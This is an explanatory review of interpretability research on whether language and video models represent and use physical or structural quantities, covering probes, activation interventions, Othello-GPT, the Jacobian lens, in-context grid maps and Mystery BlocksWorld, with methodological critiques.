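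That last comparison matters because the strongest of 5,120 correlations will look impressive even if none of the activations is related to energy. The problem is especially serious for total energy, which stays constant within each simulated run. The analysis used 20 successful runs, so there were only 20 different energies to match. Among 5,120 unrelated activations that also stayed constant within a run, the best would typically reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. A fair control would give each run a single random number, because energy would too easily correlate better than random numbers that changed at every step. Song and colleagues specify only that their random numbers had the same scale as the energy. Kinetic and potential energy are less affected because they change during a run.

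There is also a physical reason to doubt that the model tracks energy itself. Doubling every mass and the stiffness of every spring doubles the energy but leaves the motion unchanged. The prompt contains only rescaled positions, not masses or stiffnesses, so nobody could calculate the true energy from it. At best, the activations track something correlated with energy, such as how widely and how fast the masses swing.

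To see whether the forecasts depend on these activations, the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to the digits the model wrote. They multiplied the activation's value by the effect that a tiny change in it would have on the probability of those digits. In the middle layers, activations that correlated more strongly with energy also tended to contribute more, but only in successful forecasts. The third mass's position showed almost no such pattern, so the energy signal is probably more than a copy of the input. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than an intervention, because the researchers compared two rankings without changing anything in the network. Most of the failed forecasts also settled near a constant value, so the contrast may not extend to other kinds of failure.

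### Motion in video models

Joseph and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, their accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95%. It was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

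The jump appeared when the researchers probed for whether the frames were in the right order, but not when they probed for the number of objects or the content of still images, so it seems to be specific to tasks that depend on how events unfold. The direction signal also became more general at this depth. At earlier depths it had been tied to particular locations, but now a probe fitted on one half of the frame started to work on the other half.

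Probes could also read acceleration from the early layers. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not need to derive it from velocity, but their videos can't establish this. In every acceleration video, the ball starts at rest and speeds up at a constant rate for two thirds of a second, so its average speed is proportional to its acceleration. A probe could therefore predict acceleration perfectly from average speed, which was already readable in the early layers. Separating the two would require videos of balls that start at different speeds.

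They also tested whether the network uses the ball's direction of motion to recognize impossible events. The activation directions used by the two sets of probes overlapped by 7% to 13%, about as much as random directions would, and they conclude that the network does not reuse its representation of the ball's direction to recognize impossible events. But a reversal is impossible whichever way the ball was moving, so the network could use a change of direction to identify an impossible event and then represent the result separately. This test would not detect that.

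In the layers around the jump, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby parts of the video and then ran the probes again.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible (accuracy) | Image classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Between nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Between parts close in space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

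Judging possibility and representing direction both depend on local attention, while classifying still images hardly does. Blocking attention between nearby moments reduced judgments of possibility almost to chance but left direction fairly readable. The combined block, which covered a shorter span of time, nearly wiped out direction but did less damage to the judgments.

The researchers then tried to steer the direction of motion encoded in the activations. They fitted a probe to read the direction, removed the part of the activations it used, and fitted another probe to the rest. They repeated this for 25 rounds, until the probes could recover almost nothing about direction. Next, they adjusted the activations so that these probes would give a reading of 90°, and checked the result with a separate probe fitted on other videos. Before the adjustment, that probe's readings differed from 90°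 by 82.9° on average. The error was still more than 50° when the adjustment used one to five probes, but fell to 11.9° when it used 20.

The network evidently holds the direction of motion in many copies or parts, and a single successful probe finds only some of them. An intervention that changes one direction in the activations may therefore have no effect, even if the network relies on the quantity. But the experiment used another probe to measure the result, so it does not show that V-JEPA 2 would have predicted a different path for the ball. It remains open whether the model uses what the probes read.

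### Forces, stresses and contacts

*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used realistic scenes instead of single balls. The researchers placed 109 scanned objects in digital reconstructions of 53 real places, simulated how the objects fell and collided, and rendered 11,000 video sequences. For each pixel, the simulator recorded contacts, the force of gravity and the deformation of the object, which reflects the stress on it. The researchers then attached small decoders to ten vision models and trained only the decoders to predict maps of contact, gravity and motion. They did not probe for stress, so the study does not show whether these models represent it.

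The F1 score used for contacts penalizes both missed pixels and false alarms. The best model, AM-Radio, scored 57 out of 100. All ten networks were trained, so we can't tell how much of that score an untrained network would have reached. Comparing DINO with MAE partly makes up for this. They have the same architecture and learned from the same unlabeled images, but DINO scored 56.5 and MAE 28.6. The training method apparently makes a large difference to how well contacts can be read from a network's activations.

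The gravity results show how a probe can predict one quantity by relying on another that correlates with it. The force of gravity on an object is its mass times the local strength of gravity, which was 9.81 m/s² in every training video. A decoder could therefore predict the force from the object's mass, without using information about how fast it fell. When Cavada and colleagues varied gravity between 0.98 and 20 m/s², the error in the size of the force rose for all ten models. For AM-Radio, it rose from 14.0 to 33.8. The error in the force's direction did not rise, as expected, since gravity still pointed down.

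This failure reflects the limits of the decoders more than those of the vision models. A decoder trained only on videos with Earth's gravity hasn't been trained to detect any other gravity, even if the activations contain information about it. A fairer test would train the decoders on videos with several strengths of gravity and score them on strengths left out of training.

Cavada and colleagues also found stand-ins in written answers. They gave multiple-choice questions about the scenes to 56 models that take images and text, most of them open models from 2023 and 2024. Of 31 models that accept video, 12 did better when the researchers hid the object being asked about. These models probably relied on what objects of that type usually weigh or are made of.

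### Quantities nobody thought to look for

Training a probe requires the correct value for every example, so researchers can look only for quantities they have thought of and can calculate. A model that continues the spring series might track the time until each mass next turns around. A probe for energy could miss this or, if that time partly correlates with energy, lead researchers to report wrongly that the model represents energy. The risk is greater in an invented world, where the most useful quantity may have no name.

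Even for a familiar quantity, the result of probing depends on how the researcher expresses the quantity. When Joseph and colleagues probed for horizontal and vertical velocity, both seemed to emerge a third of the way through the network. When they split velocity into speed and direction instead, they found that speed was readable much earlier. In the Othello-playing network, linear probes did poorly when pieces were labeled black or white, but later linear probes did well when pieces were labeled as the current player's or the opponent's.

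A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a quantity is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the failure shows only that a linear formula cannot read the quantity from the activations the researcher tested. The network may encode it in another layer, or along a curve instead of a straight line.

Some methods start without a list of quantities. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few components at a time. The researcher then tries to work out what each component represents. Song and colleagues trained 55 sparse autoencoders on Qwen's activations. They interpreted the components by correlating them with energy, position and velocity, the same quantities as before, so they could not recognize a component that tracked something else.

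## Testing whether the model uses what can be read out

Joseph and colleagues checked their edits to V-JEPA 2's activations with another probe, but researchers have to look at a network's own output to test whether the network uses a quantity.

### Three ways to change the activations

Suppose a language model is given a cart's speed, 3 metres per second, and must calculate how far the cart goes in 10 seconds. A probe reads the speed from the model's activations *h* along a direction *d*, a vector scaled to length 1. The distance *h* extends along *d* is *h*·*d*, calculated by multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *d* and adding the results.

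A researcher can replace this value with the one from another input, such as a cart moving at 6 metres per second. They can also remove the direction, so that the value is zero for every input, or steer the model by adding a multiple of *d*. Researchers have also tried steering on Mystery BlocksWorld.

| Intervention | New activations | Result if the model uses the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | *h* + (*c* − *h*·*d*)*d* | The answer changes from 30 metres to 60 |
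| Remove | *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d* | The answer no longer depends on the stated speed |
| Add | *h* + *αd* | The answer rises as *α* rises |

Here *c* is the value of *h*·*d* for the faster cart, and *α* sets the strength of the push.

Replacement gives the most precise prediction. Many disturbances could change the answer, but few would change it to exactly 60. Researchers often copy a layer's entire activations instead of a single direction. This is easier, but it also copies everything else that differs between the two inputs.

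Of the three, only removal can show that the model needs the direction. But setting the value to zero may replace the speed rather than remove it, because zero may stand for a particular speed. If zero stands for a stationary cart, the model will answer 0 metres. Researchers often set the value to its average over many inputs instead, which keeps the activations closer to their usual range.

### Controls

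A large enough change in any direction disrupts a network, so researchers compare their intervention with random vectors of the same length. Cacioli's number-size direction did poorly on this comparison in later layers. Researchers also check whether the intervention harms unrelated abilities. If removing the speed direction also stops the model from naming the cart's colour, the damage is too general to reveal much about speed.

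Backup pathways can cause the opposite error by hiding the role of a representation the model does use. The number 3 is still in the prompt after the intervention, so attention in a later layer can read it again and restore the speed. A network may also hold several copies of a quantity, as V-JEPA 2 seems to do with direction of motion. Researchers can make the same change in every later layer. They can also clamp a suspected backup, holding it at its value from the unedited run, and see whether any remaining effect disappears.

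Some readable signals fail these tests. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examined how Gemma, an open model from Google, makes risky choices after gains and losses. A probe could detect whether a gain or loss was final or only on paper, even on new prompts. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's bets. The bets may depend more on the model's default tendencies and on the numbers in the prompt.

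Steering along a direction can also change a model's output even if the direction doesn't represent what the model has inferred about the world. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives the example of a direction that controls how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are. Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) added vectors to the activations of Walrus, a large physics model, and changed which physical phenomena it predicted. This shows that the vectors can control the predictions, but to show that a vector represents a phenomenon, researchers need an independent standard to compare it with. A board game provides one, because a short program can work out the true position after any list of moves.

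### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves, with each move written as the name of a square. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, so it had to learn even that B4 is next to C4.

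After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without the games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the lowest error rate for any layer.

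| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the network with random weights, so training must have produced most of what it read.

To edit the internal board, the researchers chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe read it as black. Each adjustment had the form

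*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *x* is the activations and *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. The term ∂*L*/∂*x* points in the direction in which *L* rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it brings the reading closer to the target. They made these edits at the most recent move, in every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal elsewhere on the board. The researchers compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the activations edited and 2.68 without. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The unreachable boards are the stronger evidence, because the network can't have memorized which moves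 follow a position that never occurs. The baseline was no edit rather than a random edit of equal size, but a random edit would hardly ever produce the correct new set of moves.

The experiment also showed that the network could undo an edit to its internal board. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc at C4 in the fifth layer, but the probe for the sixth layer showed the original colour again. Attention had probably brought in unedited information from earlier moves. When the researchers repeated the edit in later layers, the network stopped restoring the old colour. If they had edited only one layer, they might have concluded that the internal board had little effect on the network's output.

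Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that they could control the network's predicted moves with a much simpler edit, adding vectors to its activations, when they labelled pieces "mine" and "yours". These are also the labels that make linear probes succeed. The network predicts moves for both sides, so black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The internal board is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but this accuracy doesn't show that the models use it.

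The edits show that later layers use the internal board, but not how earlier layers compute it. Researchers who later tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For instance, a rule might mark B4 as flipped whenever a player has just moved to A4 and certain discs lie beyond it. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure, but their best guess was that it relied on local rules. Editing the board would work equally well either way. Local rules may fail in situations that none of them covers, which is one reason to test whether Othello networks can transfer what they learned to new tasks.

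### The Jacobian lens

The Othello researchers knew what to probe for, but in open-ended reasoning the intermediate steps could be almost anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of words without requiring researchers to choose the words in advance.

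A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, it records how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers computed this table for the current token and all later tokens in 1,000 texts, and took the average:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the activations at layer *l* and *h*_final those at the last layer. Averaging keeps general effects, such as making the word "spider" more likely sooner or later, and washes out effects that depend on one particular text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*ₗ and apply the model's usual output step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The top of the list shows what the activation tends to make the model say.

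Some of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8% later, and the answer, 49, near the end. In a separate test, they replaced activations and found that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

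To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers swap them. Each word has a direction in the activations, so they measure the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchange the two and change nothing else. Claude then answers 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps made the answer that matched the swapped-in word the model's top choice in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

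Swapping the intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps would start to work at the same depth. The difference is good evidence that Claude first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

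The researchers also found a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into two parts, one that up to 25 word directions could reproduce and the remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 60% |
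| Part that word directions can reproduce | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with word directions clamped | 6% |

The part made of word directions accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in the concept's direction but produced most of its effect on the answer. The remainder had some effect, but clamping removed most of that effect, so the remainder had acted mainly by restoring the word directions in later layers. A probe could therefore read a concept very accurately from activations that contribute almost nothing directly to the answer.

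Claude sometimes uses the same word direction for several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may calculate with small numbers in some other format, or the directions for number words may not match the ones it uses. Either way, the lens is less dependable for arithmetic than the example with 21 and 42 suggests.

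A swap that has no effect also doesn't show that the model ignores the information. In one test, Claude reported that a line of text was 46 characters long. After a swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. When Claude continued the text instead, the same swap didn't change where it broke the line, even though it needs the length for that too. It evidently keeps track of line length in a form the lens doesn't show.

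Finally, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed, so the intervention had not just broken the model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

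### How much the lens adds

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no Jacobian, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in earlier layers. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, notes that the Jacobian lens is only slightly better than the logit lens when it looks only one token ahead. Most of its measured advantage comes from including later tokens.

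That advantage helps in studying reasoning, because an intermediate step is often not the next thing the model will say. Nanda gives the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan" and looks up basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. *J-Space* (2026) compares both methods on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24. This is only one prompt, but the result fits the pattern in Claude. The objection also doesn't affect the swapping results, since the answers changed as predicted regardless of which tool found the directions.

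A replication raises a more serious doubt. Nanda reports that the core claims held up when he and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But in questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

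Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might add a general direction for Frenchness to one for capital cities and answer Paris without first identifying France. The difference in depth between the two swaps is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but it remains plausible for Qwen.

The lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can name. Many models split numbers into separate digits, so a model could represent twenty-two during a calculation and the lens would have no single token to show for it. For a nameless quantity in an invented world, the lens could at best list familiar words with related meanings.

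### Laws of materials in Gemma

In *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, Buehler (2026) applied several of these methods to physics, using Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. He tested separately which concepts he could read, whether the activations followed physical laws, and whether changing the activations changed the answers.

For the first test, he gave the model 50 descriptions of materials and collected the top words from Jacobian lenses and from a simpler method, a direct vocabulary readout. Even without the name of the mechanism, the word lists from either method were enough to identify 9 out of 10 families of mechanisms in a blinded test.

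In a further test on 72 prompts, those about the same mechanism had similar activations. Comparisons between the numbers in the prompts explained this grouping as well as the physics did, so it does not show that the model organized the prompts by their physics.

Buehler therefore compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for the direction of a physical change. For example, a metal's strength falls as its grains grow, while the stress in a spring rises as it stretches. If a model's activations reflect these laws, reversing the input should move them one way for the metal and the opposite way for the spring. Across 60 laws, this movement separated direct, inverse and neutral relationships, and its direction was correct for 39 of the 40 laws that have a direction. Controls based on wording alone scored near chance, so words such as "increase" and "decrease" are unlikely to explain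 the result. The result is evidence about Gemma rather than about metals, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating mechanisms found in a model as hypotheses to test independently in the scientific domain.

Buehler then changed selected activations, which raised or lowered the probability of the physically correct answer as intended in all 12 cases he tested. He also copied activations from prompts with the opposite outcome, and these influenced answers about other mechanisms and answers in other formats too. This breadth suggests that the copied activations contained a general signal for one answer or the other, rather than the law behind it, much as in Hindupur and colleagues' number comparisons. To show that Gemma uses a particular law, a researcher would have to change its representation of that law and find that answers about other laws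 stay the same.

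## Representations built while reading a problem

Othello-GPT learned its internal representation of the board by training on 20 million games. When a prompt introduces an unfamiliar domain, a model has to build any representation of that domain while reading the prompt.

### A hidden grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving up, down, left or right at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, only the list of words they landed on. The model's task was to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. The words are familiar, but their layout is random, so the model can't have learned it in training.

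The researchers averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences, giving each word one point in a 4,096-dimensional space. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the points varied most, and plotted the words along them. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. They also put words on a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their meanings would suggest, but by about layer 26 of 32 they were nearly opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

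The old structure remains alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the two strongest directions in the activations still held the ordinary order of the week, and the shuffled ring appeared in the next two. The model first predicted days in their usual order and switched to the shuffled order after more examples, so the most prominent pattern in the activations was not the one that determined its later answers.

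### Two measures of the map

A plot shows only two directions out of thousands, so researchers also calculate how well the full activations match the grid. Normalized Dirichlet energy compares the distances between neighbouring words with the distances between all words:

*E* = (sum of ‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖² over neighbouring pairs) / (sum of ‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖² over all pairs)

where *hᵢ* is the average activations for word *i*. A low score means that neighbours on the grid are close together in the activations. Distance correlation is the correlation between the distance separating two words in the activations and the number of steps between them on the grid.

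Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, and a model represents each by a single number.

| Numbers for A, B, C, D | Sum over neighbouring pairs | Sum over all pairs | Normalized energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 20 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

If all four states were equally far apart, the energy would be 3/6 = 0.5, because three of the six pairs are neighbours. Dividing by the sum over all pairs prevents a model from getting a low energy just by placing all the words close together.

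*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect with both measures in three of Google's Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 2, another open model. In a late layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the energy for a five-by-five grid was between about 0.07 and 0.1. It would be 40/300 ≈ 0.13 if all the words were equally far apart, and 0.016 if they formed a perfect flat grid. The layer clearly represents the grid, but a large part of the difference between words is unrelated to it.

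### A map or a by-product of copying

In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at naming valid neighbours. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

A model could also succeed by copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "bird" is a valid answer the next time "apple" appears. Park and colleagues compared Llama with an ideal copier that needs to see a word only once. With *n* words, the chance that it has seen a given one after *l* steps is about

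1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ˡ

which comes to 64% for a ring of 50 words after 50 steps. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, which did not match this curve or the curve for a copier that needs to see a word twice. But the comparison rules out only perfect copiers. A real network may need to see a pair of words many times before it copies the pair reliably.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested the copying explanation on the same model. A transformer's attention is made up of many components called heads. Previous-token heads bring information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads use that information to find the word that followed the current one earlier in the text and raise that word's probability. Arditi switched off the heads that did each job most strongly and measured how much probability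 the model gave to valid neighbours.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid neighbours | Grid visible in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | yes |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | no |

Without its induction heads, the model still had the map but lost more than half its accuracy, so the map alone is not enough for the task.

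Copying may even produce the map. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so previous-token heads mix a little of each neighbour into a word's activations. If the four states in the row start out unrelated and equally far apart, their energy is 0.5. Adding the average of its neighbours to each state lowers the energy to 2/11 ≈ 0.18, close to the 0.15 of a perfect row, although no step computes the overall order. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors, and the grid appeared after one round of mixing. He acknowledges that this does not fully explain why the grid emerges so late in the walk, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

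Interventions suggest that the map still contributes to the model's predictions. Park and colleagues shifted the activations for the last word in a walk along the top two directions to another word's place on the map. The model's top prediction was a neighbour of that word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift and 16% with a random vector. Shifting along three directions raised the figure to 68%. However, a word's place on the map also helps to identify the word. The shift may have made the activations for "apple" so similar to those for "bird" that the induction heads copied whatever had followed "bird".

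*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, another replication on Llama, by jackransome, removed three directions that held most of the grid. The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Random directions are a weak control, because three out of 4,096 contain almost no information about the words. A stricter control would remove three other directions along which the words differ. Switching off 32 of the copying heads reduced the probability to 28%, and removing the grid directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. jackransome concludes that the map is part of how the copying heads work.

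In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the activations held both layouts at once, in separate sets of directions. Steering towards one graph moved the predictions towards it, but control vectors of the same length did not. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers structure and copies at the same time. But in all these experiments the model predicts the next word in a walk, which it can do by copying. A question it could not answer by copying would test the map better.

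### Asking the model to use the map elsewhere

Lepori and colleagues call a representation flexibly deployable if it plays a causal role in contexts other than the one where it formed. They tested for this in two ways.

In the first test, the model still had to name a neighbour of the last word, but with a short delay. When the walk was the start of the model's own reply, the model could continue it immediately and did so reliably. When the walk was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated the last word from the answer, and the open models did much worse. The models represented the grid about equally well in both cases, and longer walks did not help. An induction circuit would be expected to fail this way because it looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text, and that token is now a formatting marker.

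The second test, adaptive world modeling, adds a puzzle after the walk. Suppose part of the hidden grid looks like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| city | ink | toy |
| air | baby | zoo |
| wing | cat | jam |

The model reads the walk and then a few examples of a rule, such as "ink" becoming "cat" and "toy" becoming "jam". It has to say what "city" becomes. The rule is to move two squares down, so the answer is "wing". The walk never goes directly from "city" to "wing", so copying a pair of words from it won't work.

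The open models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for one-step and two-step rules on the four-by-four grid. Even this may overstate their ability, because a model can get 33% on either rule by guessing from three words. With the one-step rule, it can pick any word seen next to "city" in the walk. With the two-step rule, only eight pairs of words on the grid fit, and the prompt shows six of them. Apart from the word in the question, only three words are missing from the examples, and one of them is the answer.

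The models could usually work out the rule. When Lepori and colleagues used a prompt that stated every word's coordinates, some of the same models scored over 75% on the four-by-four grid. Their difficulty was turning the walk into a layout they could use in the puzzle.

A word's activations reflected the grid less accurately when it appeared in the examples than when it appeared in the walk. Lepori and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not use the map to learn the rule. Arditi's explanation would also predict this loss of accuracy, because a word in the examples follows a label such as "Input", so previous-token heads mix in the label instead of a grid neighbour.

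Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. They mostly measured performance and did not edit the map to check whether the answers changed. Their evidence shows that the map is not enough to solve the puzzle, but it could still have contributed to the models' correct answers.

### Reasoning models on the same puzzle

Reasoning models can also write down which words are neighbours and work out the grid in text. Lepori and colleagues gave the puzzle to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with walks of 1,500 tokens. They plot the scores but don't give exact figures. Several of these models did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

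The two Gemini models solved the puzzle almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they too could learn the rule. When they were asked to describe the structure behind a walk, their answers usually included a grid of the right size. The grading was lenient because it did not require a model to place any words correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid and the type of rule helped, but did not make them fully accurate.

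Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores, but switching reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised Flash's scores substantially. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then relied on its activations instead of a faulty written analysis, but they had no access to those activations to check. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

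### Mystery BlocksWorld

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, also from February 2026, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues came to a more positive conclusion. They studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on the block-stacking puzzles of BlocksWorld. The solver can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another or unstack it. In the best-known renaming, these actions become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The prompt states all the rules, such as what must be true before an "attack" and what changes after it.

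QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with the ordinary names but only about a third after this renaming, even though it wrote more than four times as much (around 16,000 tokens). Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, solved none of the renamed puzzles.

The researchers tried 15 renamings, and accuracy depended heavily on the words chosen. It was 5% when the actions had gardening names, such as "plant" and "harvest", and 48% with the unrelated verbs "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask". Words already related by a common subject seem harder to reinterpret.

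QwQ solved 65% of the puzzles in a version that used random strings such as "tltezi". It recognized the puzzles as BlocksWorld, translated the strings back and needed only about 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that a version of the renamed puzzles was in the training data, and they left the random strings out of their analysis of representations. A later version supports this suspicion, because accuracy was only 29% with invented words such as "flixate", which also had no established meaning.

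### Different names, similar activations

Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked how the model's representation of each action changed by averaging the activations for the action's name at regular points in the reasoning and subtracting the average over all four actions. If the model learns what the actions do, its representation of "attack" in one version should come to resemble its representation of "illuminate" in another, because both mean "pick up". This similarity rose as the model reasoned and levelled off at roughly 7,000 tokens, around the time the model stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. Meanwhile, the representations of different actions became less similar.

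The activations also became similar to those for "pick up" in ordinary BlocksWorld. That similarity was close to zero at the start of the ordinary puzzles and grew as the model worked on them, so it reflects the action's role in the puzzle more than the everyday meaning of "pick up". The model may be building a representation of the renamed actions from their rules, or, because BlocksWorld is well known, it may be mapping them onto a puzzle it already knows. QwQ did not mention BlocksWorld in its reasoning on the other versions, but it may have made the connection without writing it down.

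This adaptation does not depend on training in long reasoning. When QwQ's base model processed QwQ's reasoning, its activations converged in nearly the same way, only slightly more slowly. The same happened in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1, which solved just 8% of the puzzles in the best-known renaming, so a model can evidently develop these representations and still fail at the task. Part of the convergence may reflect the surrounding text, since names for the same action tend to appear in similar sentences.

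### Does the adaptation help?

Kharlapenko and colleagues then tested whether QwQ uses these representations. They collected vectors for each action and each state of the blocks from late in successful attempts, and mixed them into the activations early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles. Wherever the name of an action or state appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activations *h* with

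*h*′ = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*

where *v* is the late vector for that name, and rescaled the result to the original length of *h*. If the late vectors contain useful knowledge of the puzzle, the model should benefit from having them sooner.

In the best-known renaming, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%. This was the best result among four layers, and the gain was larger than in any other renaming. Across 14 renamings, the average effects at layer 20 were much smaller.

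| Vectors added at layer 20 | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From the same renaming | +1.6 | 0.8 |
| Averaged over all renamings | +1.8 | 1.0 |
| Random, with the same length | −0.4 | 1.1 |

The two gains are barely statistically significant by the researchers' test. The researchers ran eight such tests across layers and types of vector, and none of the results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The vectors averaged over all renamings did at least as well as those from the same renaming, which suggests that the benefit did not depend on particular words.

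The other controls gave mixed results. Subtracting an action's own vector lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting another action's vector, as expected if the model depends on the right vector. In the first layers, however, random vectors also improved accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings. From about layer 30, adding the wrong actions' vectors helped about as much as adding the right ones. In another experiment, the model kept reasonable accuracy even when the researchers gave all the actions the same vector for part of the reasoning. It may have recovered the differences from the text. Together, the results make it plausible that QwQ uses the adapted representations, but the measured effect is small.

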